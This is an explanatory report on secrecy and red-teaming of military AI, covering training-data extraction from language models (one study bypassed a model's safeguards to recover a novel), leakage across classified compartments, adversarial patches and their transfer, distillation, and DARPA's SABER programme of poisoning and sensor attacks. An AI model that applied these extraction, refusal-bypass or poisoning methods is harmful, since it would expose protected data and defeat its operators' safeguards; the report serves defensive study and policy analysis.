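A programme may have a security classification guide but not keep it accurate. In the 2022 *Audit of the Development and Maintenance of Department of Defense Security Classification Guides*, the department's inspector general asked it to account for every guide it had. The auditors sampled 50 of 1,501 guides and projected that officials had not consistently maintained 83.7% of the total, according to Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between about 73% and 94%. The auditors warned that inaccurate guides can lead staff to classify too much, which hides programmes from scrutiny, or too little, which exposes them to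 the enemy. The department's separate *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* cut the number of guides by 15%.

Pentagon officials are supposed to review each guide at least every five years. That may be often enough for a tank but too seldom for an AI system. Maven gained its language models well within a decade of its first guide, and these introduced new kinds of secrets, such as the standing instructions that developers give a model.

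### How weights can hold secrets

A model's weights can contain parts of its training text, because a model can learn to predict a passage by memorising it. An attacker can extract the passage by giving the model the beginning and letting it continue.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) measured how often language models reproduce their training text word for word. Given 50 tokens from a training passage, a model with 6 billion parameters reproduced the text that followed for 33% of the passages tested. Given 450 tokens, it did so for 65%. They chose many passages that appeared repeatedly in the training data, so ordinary text would give much lower figures. They estimated that the model had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Larger models memorised more, and every model was more likely to memorise text that was repeated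 many times in the training data.

Commercial chatbots also leak training text, although their developers train them to refuse such requests. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on unusual prompts to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the first Harry Potter novel from four commercial models. They recovered 77% of the book, almost word for word, from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. They recovered 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

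A famous novel is an extreme case because the web contains many copies and quotations of it. A model trained on an intelligence report only once, among billions of other documents, is much less likely to repeat it. Fine-tuning increases the risk because developers often train the model on a small set of documents several times. Intelligence reports also repeat one another, so an agent's name might appear in hundreds of them. A paraphrase that includes the name would expose the agent as much as a copied sentence would, and a filter that looks for copied text would miss it.

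An enemy who steals a model's weights has an advantage over one who can only send it questions, because the thief can try millions of prompts without leaving a log and can retrain the model to stop refusing. For this reason, as Breaking Defense (2024) put it, the Pentagon must protect both its data and the algorithms trained on it.

Vision models reveal less text, but a launcher detector's list of possible labels still shows which launchers its owner knows about and, by omission, which ones the owner may not know about.

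It seems reasonable to treat weights trained on Secret data as Secret. The Pentagon's definition of derivative classification includes generating classified information "in new form", and weights fit that description fairly well. A new document made from several classified sources has to stay classified for as long as the source with the longest classification period. If the same rule applied to weights, one report with a 25-year classification could keep a whole model classified for 25 years, even if the rest of its training data became public after ten.

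### The plan to train on classified data

Until 2026 the Pentagon allowed commercial language models to process classified documents but not to be trained on them. In March, MIT Technology Review reported that this might change, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train separate military versions of their models in data centres accredited for secret work. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials planned to test this first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. It is not publicly known whether training on classified data has begun.

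Training a model on classified data is attractive because the model could learn from past operations that never became public, and so give more accurate and detailed answers, as Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* explains. The model might also connect reports that no analyst would have thought to search for together.

The main danger comes from inside the department. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, pointed out that if the whole department shared one model, people could receive information they had no clearance to see. *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon’s most ...* (German, 2026) gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares secret files for use with AI. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from agents in China, but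 could ask a model trained on everything for those agents' real names.

Even a very low rate of accidental disclosure could matter. Suppose one in every million answers from a shared model reveals something the user should not see. If 100,000 users each ask ten questions a day, they will receive an average of one such answer daily. Some may not notice, but a spy among them would be deliberately seeking these answers and would get them more often than the average user.

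The Pentagon could avoid the problem by giving the model only to people cleared for everything it learned, but that would exclude most of the people it is meant to help. It could train a separate model for each group of users. Ten compartments have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations. Real users would need far fewer, but each model would take time and computing power to train. The Pentagon could also train one model to refuse questions from people without the right clearance. Secrecy would then depend on those trained refusals, and Ahmed and colleagues bypassed one model's refusals and got almost the whole novel from it.

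The alternative already in use is retrieval, in which the model looks up secrets instead of being trained on them. The commercial model runs on a secure server, and the software searches only the documents that the Iraq analyst may use. The model never receives the China reports, so no prompt can extract them from it. According to German, such systems often delete the questions and answers when the session ends. ClearanceJobs (2024) reported that the CIA took a similar approach in 2024 with a Microsoft model that was cut off from the internet and could read files but not learn from them.

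Retrieval is also easier to correct. If someone puts a document in the wrong library, an administrator can delete it, but nobody can reliably remove one document from a model's weights without retraining the model. Retrieval still depends on accurate permissions, and it cannot find connections across compartments that the analyst isn't allowed to enter. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls this a "Catch-22", because a model trained on too little information cannot do its job, and one trained on enough contains too much. Raymond's company sells retrieval software, so he has an interest in the comparison, but his point about compartments does not depend on his product.

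Frequent changes of model make training on secrets more expensive. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on one company had been a mistake and that the department wanted several models because the leading model changes so often, Vincent reported. A department that trained its secrets into a model's weights would have to repeat the training for each new model, and then guard or destroy the old one. If it kept the secrets in a library of documents instead, it could use the same library with whichever model was best.

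### What the March 2026 notice forbids

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification across the government, issued rules for AI on 30 March 2026. The rules forbid agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any other environment not accredited for such information (ISOO, 2026). The ban also covers controlled unclassified information, meaning material that is sensitive but not secret, such as some technical drawings.

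Users cannot always tell whether a system passes this test. In 2024 Breaking Defense described products that appeared to run in a secure government cloud but sent users' questions to a commercial model elsewhere. ISOO therefore tells agencies to involve their technology and security staff before allowing classified information on a system. ISOO does not define "control", which leaves some doubt about whether networks that a company hosts for an agency under contract pass the test.

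ISOO distinguishes three kinds of system by how information moves through them:

- An open system may change its answers or its weights in response to what users and sensors feed it. One example is a chatbot that learns from its conversations.
- A closed system stays as it is until its developers deliberately change it.
- A one-way system takes in outside information, such as web pages or licensed data, but does not use or pass on what a user enters beyond the session or a boundary set by its administrator.

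ISOO neither approves nor bans any of these types of system. An open system could be lawful on an isolated, accredited network, but a closed system on the public internet could not lawfully be given classified information. The distinction is useful mainly because it prompts an agency to check where a user's question goes and whether the system will store it.

The definition of a closed system does not quite fit language models. ISOO expects such a system to give the same output for the same input, but a language model with fixed weights often answers the same question differently because the software usually chooses each token partly at random. This does not affect secrecy, since the model still learns nothing from its users.

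A model that the Pentagon trained on classified reports and then froze would also count as closed, yet it could reveal one compartment's secrets to a user from another. ISOO reminds agencies that the ordinary rules on clearance and need-to-know still apply, but it does not explain how to enforce them within a single set of weights. A one-way system makes an analyst's questions less likely to leak, but it still takes in outside material, including any false reports or hidden instructions an enemy has planted there.

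## Does secrecy make a learned system harder to attack?

An enemy who has the weights of a model that detects launchers can test thousands of paint patterns on a computer and use the one that hides a launcher best, while an enemy without the weights has to guess. Armed forces keep weights classified partly for this reason. But many security specialists distrust "security by obscurity", their term for any defence that depends on the enemy not knowing how a system works.

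### The case for secrecy

An attacker without the weights has to query the model or develop the attack on another model and hope it transfers. A classified network allows few queries, if any, and an enemy can't easily tell from the other side's actions whether a disguise worked.

Published experiments may therefore exaggerate the danger. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research proposals, points out that most studies assume an attacker who has the weights and complete control over the input. It treats those results as an upper limit and says it is not yet known how close a real attacker could come.

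Doubt about whether an attack will work may also deter an attacker. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen model. A spammer loses little by trying, but a missile crew that relies on a painted pattern could die if it fails, so the crew may prefer to park under trees. The defender gains only a little from this, because ordinary concealment often works better than adversarial patterns, as Zhang and colleagues argued in their RAND study.

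*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) argues on theoretical grounds that a defender starts at a disadvantage if the system must withstand unlimited probing by an attacker the defender knows nothing about. Hiding information is one way to reduce that disadvantage.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers, including that the system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Armies had begun to send many more messages by telegraph, and an enemy who captured a codebook could read all the traffic that relied on it. Kerckhoffs wanted the secrecy to lie in a short key that soldiers could memorise and change at will. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

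In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply this to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

Weights do poorly on the first condition. A computer can generate a new cipher key in a fraction of a second, but training and testing a new detector takes far longer, and a replacement trained on the same images may have the same weaknesses. Weights do somewhat better on the second condition, since an attacker who sends queries can build a similar model but not an exact copy.

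In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) proposed a public classifier that transforms each input according to a secret key. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assumed that the attacker knows the method but not the key, so their defence does not cover an attacker who has obtained the key.

Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a valid secret. For example, the software could crop and rotate each image by a random amount before passing it to the detector. Attackers may know the range of possible rotations but not which one comes next. But they can design a pattern that works on average across that range, as the makers of physical patches already do to cope with different viewing angles.

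The secret most like a cryptographic key may lie outside the model, in the choice of which convoys analysts inspect. If they inspect a random 2% of the convoys that triggered no alert, they can draw a new sample every day, and an enemy who learns yesterday's sample gains nothing. Keeping the sample secret protects the whole operation, but it does not make the model harder to fool.

### What the experiments show

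Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much less often attacks succeed when the attacker lacks the target's weights. They trained 60 detectors to recognise faces that software had altered or generated, and slightly changed 2,000 fake images so that a detector would classify them as genuine. Both of their attack methods succeeded more than 99% of the time when they used the target's weights, but average success fell to 7% for one method and 20% for the other when they designed the changes on a different detector.

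Success varies widely between pairs of detectors, which the averages don't show. Mamede and colleagues therefore also took versions of each image made on many other detectors and counted the images with at least one version that fooled the target. They left out any detector that shared the target's basic design or had learned from all the fake images the target was trained on. Even so, 64% of the images had at least one version that worked.

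That figure applies only if the attacker can find the version that works. The pool contained 30 or 40 detectors, depending on the target, and two attack methods, so each image had 60 or 80 versions. Someone posting fakes online could upload them all, but an army can't paint one launcher in 60 patterns at once. If it painted 60 launchers, each in a different pattern, it could expect to hide about 4 to 12 at the average rates, even if paint worked as well as digital changes.

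Results for object detectors vary more. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) describes an attack that used a detector's weights to cut that detector's mean average precision from 33.5 to 0.02. The same kind of attack cut precision only from 53.7 to between 43 and 45 when transferred to a detector with a different internal network. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports much better transfer for digital changes designed on YOLOv8, a widely used detector. *CDUPatch* (2025) tested digital patches on drone images of vehicles, and *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) designed patterned clothing to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted above a street.

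An attacker who can query a system does not need a model similar to it. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) pasted a trial patch into an image, read the detector's confidence score, and adjusted the patch's position, pattern and size until the score fell sharply.

| Target | What the attacker used | Success | Source |
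|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detectors | The target's weights | Over 99% | Mamede and colleagues |
| Deepfake detectors | One other detector, on average | 7–20% | Mamede and colleagues |
| Deepfake detectors | The best of 30–40 dissimilar detectors | 64% | Mamede and colleagues |
| Three object detectors | YOLOv8 | 74–84% | *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks* |
| Three vehicle detectors | YOLOv5 | 48–57% | *CDUPatch* |
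| YOLO pedestrian detectors | Another version of YOLO | Up to 87% | Huang and colleagues |
| Faster R-CNN, a different design | YOLO | 4–30% | Huang and colleagues |
| Three object detectors | Queries that return confidence scores | 59–90% | MohajerAnsari and colleagues |

These studies used different images and definitions of success, so small differences between rows mean little. The 90% figure for Faster R-CNN is doubtful because MohajerAnsari and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if confidence fell by at least 0.25, but they report a typical fall of 0.075 for that detector.

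Secrecy helps most against attacks that rely on querying the model. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give the median number of queries for an attack on YOLOv5 as 49 in one place and 1,079 in another. An enemy limited to one attempt a day would need almost three years to make 1,079. The scene would change each time, and the enemy would never see a confidence score.

Secrecy helps much less reliably against transfer attacks. Between object detectors, attacks transfer at rates from 4% to 87%, and a defender who doesn't know which models the enemy has can't tell which rate to expect. Better attack methods can also raise the rate. In the YOLOv8 study, an older attack transferred only 16% of the time.

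Shrestha and colleagues tested roof decals and found that having to print an attack makes it harder, even for an attacker who has the model's weights. Where physical limits already defeat an attacker who knows everything about the model, hiding the weights adds little protection.

### Why attacks transfer

When developers fine-tune a public model to build a vision system, that model is usually a backbone, a network that has already learned to turn an image into a list of numbers describing its features. A launcher detector and a tumour detector may therefore share most of their early training, along with its weaknesses. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) note in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* that developers use the same public backbones for tasks as different as classifying images and estimating distances.

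Arakelyan and colleagues tested what an attacker can do with the backbone alone. They fine-tuned 352 image classifiers from 21 families of public backbones. Their attack alters an image *x* into *x′* to maximise

1 − cos(*B*(*x*), *B*(*x′*)),

where *B*(*x*) is the backbone's list of numbers for the image and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The attacker needs no labels and no knowledge of the final task. If the backbone describes a launcher in terms that no longer resemble a launcher, the layers built on top will probably get it wrong too. This simple attack beat a strong query-based method and came close to white-box success. Having the backbone's weights was about as useful as knowing everything else about how the developers had tuned the target.

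Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that shared one characteristic with pairs that did not, holding the other characteristics fixed. The table shows how many percentage points each shared characteristic added to the success rates of their two attacks.

| What the two detectors shared | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone design | 22 | 13 |
| Data used for early training | 9 | 21 |
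| Fake images used for fine-tuning | 3 | 19 |
| Only the broad type of network | 4 | 7 |

Public datasets matter because models of different designs may learn the same unreliable cues from the same pictures. Mamede and colleagues offer this as an interpretation; they did not examine what the detectors had learned.

A force could hide which backbone it used, but developers tend to choose from a short list. If 20 backbones are plausible, the secret is about as strong as a password with 20 possible values, and the enemy can design a pattern against all 20 at once. Classified imagery is harder to imitate, so a detector trained mainly on it should be harder to attack, though neither experiment tested such a detector.

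### Does copying the public model reveal the military tool?

The language models in Maven are closely related to products that anyone can buy. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum (2026) argues that adversaries do not need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can copy the logic of the underlying public models through distillation. They do this by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. A firewall around the Pentagon's version does not prevent this, because adversaries can get the answers from the public version.

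Distillation is also an ordinary engineering method, which developers use to make smaller versions of their own models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Elbaum is concerned about unauthorised copying. He cites Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, sent Claude millions of queries through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that researchers linked to China's armed forces and defence industry have published much of the work on how to distil models without being detected. It adds that distilled models are already used, or proposed for use, in surveillance and in military and cyber operations.

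On one public leaderboard, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in 2026. Elbaum thinks distillation explains a significant part of this, mainly because Chinese companies lack the computing power to have caught up by other means. He accepts that the exact share would be hard to measure.

His argument is about which country has the better models and has less bearing on whether an enemy can attack Maven. An enemy can test a hidden instruction directly on ChatGPT. A distilled copy would let the enemy test in private, with full access to the copy's weights. But those weights differ from the original's, so the attack would still have to transfer, first to the public model and then to the version the Pentagon has tuned.

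Copying a model also doesn't give an enemy most of the system around it. Suppose an enemy wants a false news story about the 14th Missile Brigade to reach an American commander. The copy might help the enemy word the story, but it would not reveal which sources the tool searches, how the tool weighs a local news site against a satellite report, or whether an analyst checks the result. A copied chatbot also would not reveal anything about the separate vision models used to look for launchers.

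Elbaum concedes much of this. He says access to the best models is necessary but not sufficient for an advantage, and he expects fresh data from the war zone to set military tools apart once rivals have equally good models. Grossman (2026) similarly defines the advantage as collecting data, building models and deploying them while preventing the enemy from doing the same. There is therefore still reason to hide the data, settings and procedures even if the enemy has a perfect copy of the base model.

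To keep the United States ahead of its rivals, Elbaum proposes that the government pay AI companies to give the military exclusive use of important new models before their public release. With new models arriving every four to six months, he argues, a rival would finish copying one just as the United States moved to the next. But during the exclusive period, the armed forces would rely on a model that outside researchers had not yet had a chance to attack, a security risk he does not discuss.

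### How secrets end

A former official at the US National Security Agency's computer security centre told the researcher Steven Bellovin that staff there assumed the Kremlin received the first unit of every new device. A drone that carries its own detector may crash in enemy territory with the weights on board. Encryption helps, but the drone has to decrypt the weights to use them. DARPA takes the risk seriously enough to let researchers in its SABER programme propose ways to extract weights from a vehicle's computer.

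Keeping weights on a guarded server makes them harder to capture, but people who work there can still leak them. Suppose each person with access to a secret has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If 50 engineers can copy the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 0.5%. If 100,000 users can see that the tool misses launchers in snow, a leak is almost certain. A tool's behaviour is therefore harder to keep secret than its weights.

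A force may not notice that its model has been copied, because the original file stays in place. If it does notice, retraining the same model may not be enough to stop attacks built on the copy. In the experiment by Mamede and colleagues, the more transferable attack succeeded 27–33% of the time between detectors that shared the same early training, and 6–12% of the time between detectors that did not. This suggests that starting again from a different public model would give better protection, though the result may not hold for launcher detectors.

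### What secrecy costs the defender

Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that other researchers had quickly found errors in most published defences against adversarial examples. They could find these errors because the designers had described their work. A classified defence with the same kind of error might stay in service until an enemy found the flaw.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use game theory to ask who finds a flaw first. In their model, honest and malicious hackers choose which system to examine, and whoever finds a flaw first wins a reward. Hacker *i* wins with probability

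*w*(*s*ᵢ) / Σ*w*(*s*ⱼ),

where *s* is skill, *w* rises with skill, and the sum covers everyone examining that system. An open system costs nothing to examine, but a closed one does. Malicious hackers tend to gain more from a flaw, so more of them are willing to pay.

For example, suppose a flaw is worth 10 to an honest researcher and 100 to a criminal, examining the closed system costs 20, and each has an even chance of finding the flaw first. The researcher's expected gain is only 5, so he stays away, while the criminal expects to gain 50 and goes ahead. Park and Park prove that whoever finds a flaw in a closed system is more likely to be malicious than whoever finds one in an open system. If there are enough hackers, closed systems are also more likely to be attacked overall.

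Classified systems fit the second result less well. If a system attracts five hackers on average, the chance that it attracts none is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, so secrecy almost never keeps everyone out. If a guarded network attracts only 0.1 on average, that chance is e⁻⁰·¹, or about 90%, and secrecy may well protect it. A government can also pay cleared testers to look. The model also assumes that a weakness can be fixed once someone honest finds it, which is less certain for a learned weakness than for an ordinary bug.

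Secrecy can also stop a warning from reaching people who need it. Suppose a drone programme discovers that a pattern defeats the public backbone it uses, and classifies the discovery. A satellite programme built on the same backbone may never hear of it, and an ally may wait months for permission to read the report. The backbone's developers, who could repair the next version, may have no clearances.

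Secrecy takes away some of the public's ability to judge what its government is doing. Outsiders still cannot tell whether AI contributed to the strike on the Minab school. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in August 2026, while the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures.

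Defenders of secrecy reply that cleared people can share the details among themselves. DARPA plans for this in SABER, where a government team will compile attack methods and lessons for wider use. Such sharing would help the satellite programme, as long as someone records which systems use which components. It would do less to make up for the lack of outside testers. If each tester has a 1% chance of finding a certain flaw, 20 cleared testers together have an 18% chance, while 1,000 outsiders would almost certainly find it. A force can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and outside testing by letting anyone attack the public backbone and reserving the military version for cleared teams.

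### What to hide, and for how long

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) warns against relying on obscurity as the main protection but accepts it as one measure among several. For a military tool, this means classifying the weights but designing the tool as if the enemy had them.

An unfixed failure is the most important thing to keep secret, because any driver who learns of it can exploit it. It should stay secret until every system that shares the weakness has been fixed, but the commanders and allies who rely on those systems need to know about it at once. Weights and training images should stay secret for as long as any later model draws heavily on them, which may be years after the original model is retired.

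Keeping alert thresholds secret stops being useful sooner, because an enemy can infer them by watching which convoys attract a drone. Changing the thresholds every few weeks would probably do more good than keeping the same ones secret for ten years. A list of random inspections needs to stay secret only until the inspections are over.

The name of the public base model is hardly worth hiding, because an enemy can prepare for all the likely ones. Publishing the general design of a defence may even help, since friendly researchers then have a chance to break it first. Oversight committees need the full error rates, but the public could be given just an overall rate, such as that a detector misses 15% of launchers. An enemy would learn little from that, but would learn a great deal if it knew that the detector misses most launchers under fresh snow.

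## How do red teams attack a military AI system, and what does a passed test show?

A force can't fix or hide its detector's trouble with fresh snow until someone on its own side discovers it. Ordinary testers check whether a tool works in the conditions its designers expected, while a red team plays the enemy and looks for conditions in which the tool fails.

### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" goes back to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which used blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to RAND's Cold War simulations, in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency (NSA) began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems.

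In 1997, an NSA red team simulated attacks on American military networks and critical infrastructure in a classified exercise called Eligible Receiver, using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. According to Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026), the defences proved inadequate, and the findings led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command. The result must have been more alarming because any enemy could have obtained the same tools.

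Few AI researchers had heard of red-teaming when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice lost something when it moved into AI. Military red teams used to question a plan's assumptions before anyone carried it out, but most AI red teams look for bad answers from a finished model. Before anyone built a launcher detector, a red team of the older kind might have asked what would happen if the enemy put out 150 dummy launchers.

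### Testing a model and testing a system

A red team can test the model alone, by sending it inputs and looking for wrong or harmful outputs, or it can try to make the whole system fail, including the sensors, databases, networks and people around the model. A system can pass one test and fail the other. A detector might withstand every printed patch meant to fool it, yet anyone who guesses the password to its image database could corrupt its next round of training. Another detector might be fooled by a simple patch but do no harm, because the software checks each result against radar.

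*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that real attackers go for the weakest link, whether or not it involves AI. It cites a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on ordinary cyber red-teaming. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning a network or breaking into ordinary software. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, especially for military teams, which seldom publish. However, Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who runs DARPA's SABER programme, also called existing work "overly focused on the model" in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*.

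Some specialists would keep AI red teams separate from those that test ordinary software, because they fear that methods designed for ordinary software will give a young field the wrong structure. That may be a reason to train AI testers separately, but it is a weaker reason to test military systems separately, since an enemy intelligence service can use both hackers and machine-learning engineers in the same operation.

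### Why SABER exists

The Pentagon has long-established procedures for attacking a weapon's computers during operational testing, the trials held under conditions close to those of war before troops rely on the weapon. DARPA found no equivalent for attacks on AI. In March 2025, it told potential contractors that the Pentagon lacked suitable tools, written procedures, a testing ground, and rules for certifying AI red teams.

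SABER is a 24-month attempt to build one such team as a model for others. DARPA hopes to pass the team's methods on to Cyber Command and the Pentagon's operational test office. The test office's staffing and legal protection will affect how much it can use them.

The programme also tests DARPA's hypothesis that a red team with specialised tools will assess AI systems more effectively than one without them. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says researchers already know various ways to attack AI, but have not fully explored how an enemy could combine them to cause real harm in battle.

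### Four kinds of attack

SABER's red team can use physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic methods. A physical attack changes the scene, for example with a patch printed on glare-resistant material. Adversarial AI means computing an input that will mislead the model. Cyber attacks break into computers, and electronic warfare uses signals to interfere with sensors. The team can combine these methods into what DARPA calls an AI kill chain, for instance by hacking in to steal a model's weights and using them to design a better patch.

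DARPA identifies eight points where an enemy could interfere with a drone or vehicle and the computers that support it. These points fall into five groups.

| Part of the system | What the red team might do there |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | Arrange scenes that will corrupt future training images, or add a patch or backdoor trigger |
| Sensors | Interfere with them directly, or corrupt the data they send back |
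| Training database | Break in and alter the data |
| Model | Change it directly, or probe it to recover its secrets |
| Live data feed | Degrade what the model receives in use |

In DARPA's SABER program, every attack must work through the AI. The red team may hack a sensor so that the vehicle's software steers the wrong way, but it may not hack the steering itself. This rule makes sense because existing cyber tests already cover attacks on the steering. But it also means SABER cannot show whether the AI is the easiest part of the vehicle to attack. A vehicle whose cameras are hard to mislead might still have brakes that a hacker could easily disable.

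### What the testers know in advance

DARPA wrote in its call for proposals that testers would have to find their own way into the system, as an enemy would. They would not get passwords, preinstalled backdoors or the model's weights before an attack.

DARPA qualified this later the same month in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The red team will get general information about each system, and the experiments will include white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. DARPA does not define "hidden-box", but it presumably means that the attacker cannot even query the model. The two documents are compatible if most attacks start with no access and some trials grant more access for comparison.

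Those comparisons could be among the most useful results of the programme. Suppose a patch slows a vehicle by 40% when the patch's designers have the model's weights and by 35% when they don't. Keeping the weights secret would then add little protection against patches. If the second figure were 5%, secrecy would protect the vehicle a great deal more. Laboratory studies of transfer can only suggest which case is more likely in the field.

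### The vehicle and the drone

SABER has two nine-month exercises. Contractors develop the attack tools, and a government team plans and carries out the attacks. The blue team, made up of the developers of the vehicles and drones, supplies them for testing. Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing methods, which gives DARPA a baseline for judging the new ones.

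In the ground exercise, a self-driving vehicle crosses rough terrain to reach a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. One potential contractor assumed in a question that the vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, but DARPA did not confirm this in its answer. RACER would be a plausible choice because its vehicles drove off-road without satellite navigation or mapped routes in demonstrations described in Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026).

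Average speed is easy to measure, and it falls if the vehicle stops, hesitates or takes a detour. But it does not capture every dangerous failure, because an attack that made the vehicle mistake a soldier for a bush might not slow it down.

The second exercise uses small helicopter-style drones with an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one. Their AI is meant to complete a mission after jamming cuts the link to the human operator. The red team tries to make reconnaissance and strike missions fail by manipulating what the drone's sensors record. DARPA chose two systems that differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and freedom of movement, hoping that methods that work on both will also work on others. Two systems are a small sample, but an attack that worked on both would be worth trying elsewhere.

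Both exercises include a system for retraining the model, so the red team can try poisoning as well as deception. When a contractor asked whether the blue team would definitely train on the poisoned data, DARPA replied that there were "no guarantees", just as there would be none for a real enemy. The exercises will also examine whether attacks work better when they are hard to notice.

### Clearances, contracts and results

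Participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance. The lead contractor on each team must be an American organisation with at least three cleared US citizens in key management posts. DARPA must approve any publication. Researchers without clearances may be able to do some unclassified work between the exercises.

DARPA also excludes any technique classified above Secret, which makes the exercises easier to run and their lessons easier to share. However, if American agencies know of an attack so effective that they classify it Top Secret, the red team will not try it, even though a capable enemy might have discovered it too.

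No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. DARPA originally planned to start in November 2025. It awarded BAE Systems a contract on 1 February 2026, according to its notice. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the contract is worth $3.9 million and covers physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic techniques. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

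If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground exercise started in June and will end in February 2027, and the drone exercise will run until November 2027. Three of the first four experiments would already have taken place. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well the attacks worked from the lack of published results, and DARPA may never release the most important findings.

### How DARPA scores an attack

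DARPA measures the red team's success with a formula called ARTE, for AI Red Team Effectiveness:

ARTE = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the share of the system's performance that survives the attack. If a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and the attack slows it to 8, *P* is 0.4. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, scaled from 0 to 1. The three *θ* values set the relative importance of *P*, *T* and *C*. A higher score means a better attack, and the red team can raise it by doing more damage, working faster or spending less.

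Suppose one attack is quick and cheap but leaves the vehicle with 40% of its speed, while a more thorough one leaves it with 20% but takes three times as much time and money. The table scores both attacks and the option of doing nothing.

| Attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | ARTE with weights 1, 1, 1 | ARTE with weights 3, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| Thorough | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
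| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

With equal weights, the quick attack wins with a score of 1/(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 1.25. When damage matters much more than time and cost, the thorough attack wins. In its briefing slides, DARPA specifies that the three weights add up to one. Rescaling the weights to fit multiplies every score in a column by the same number, so the rankings do not change.

Choosing the weights is therefore a military judgement. A patrol that meets an unexpected vehicle needs an attack it can deliver within an hour, but a state preparing for war can spend years on one. DARPA intends to set the weights to suit each exercise. Equal weights would work poorly here, since doing nothing would score higher than an attack that cut the vehicle's speed by 80%.

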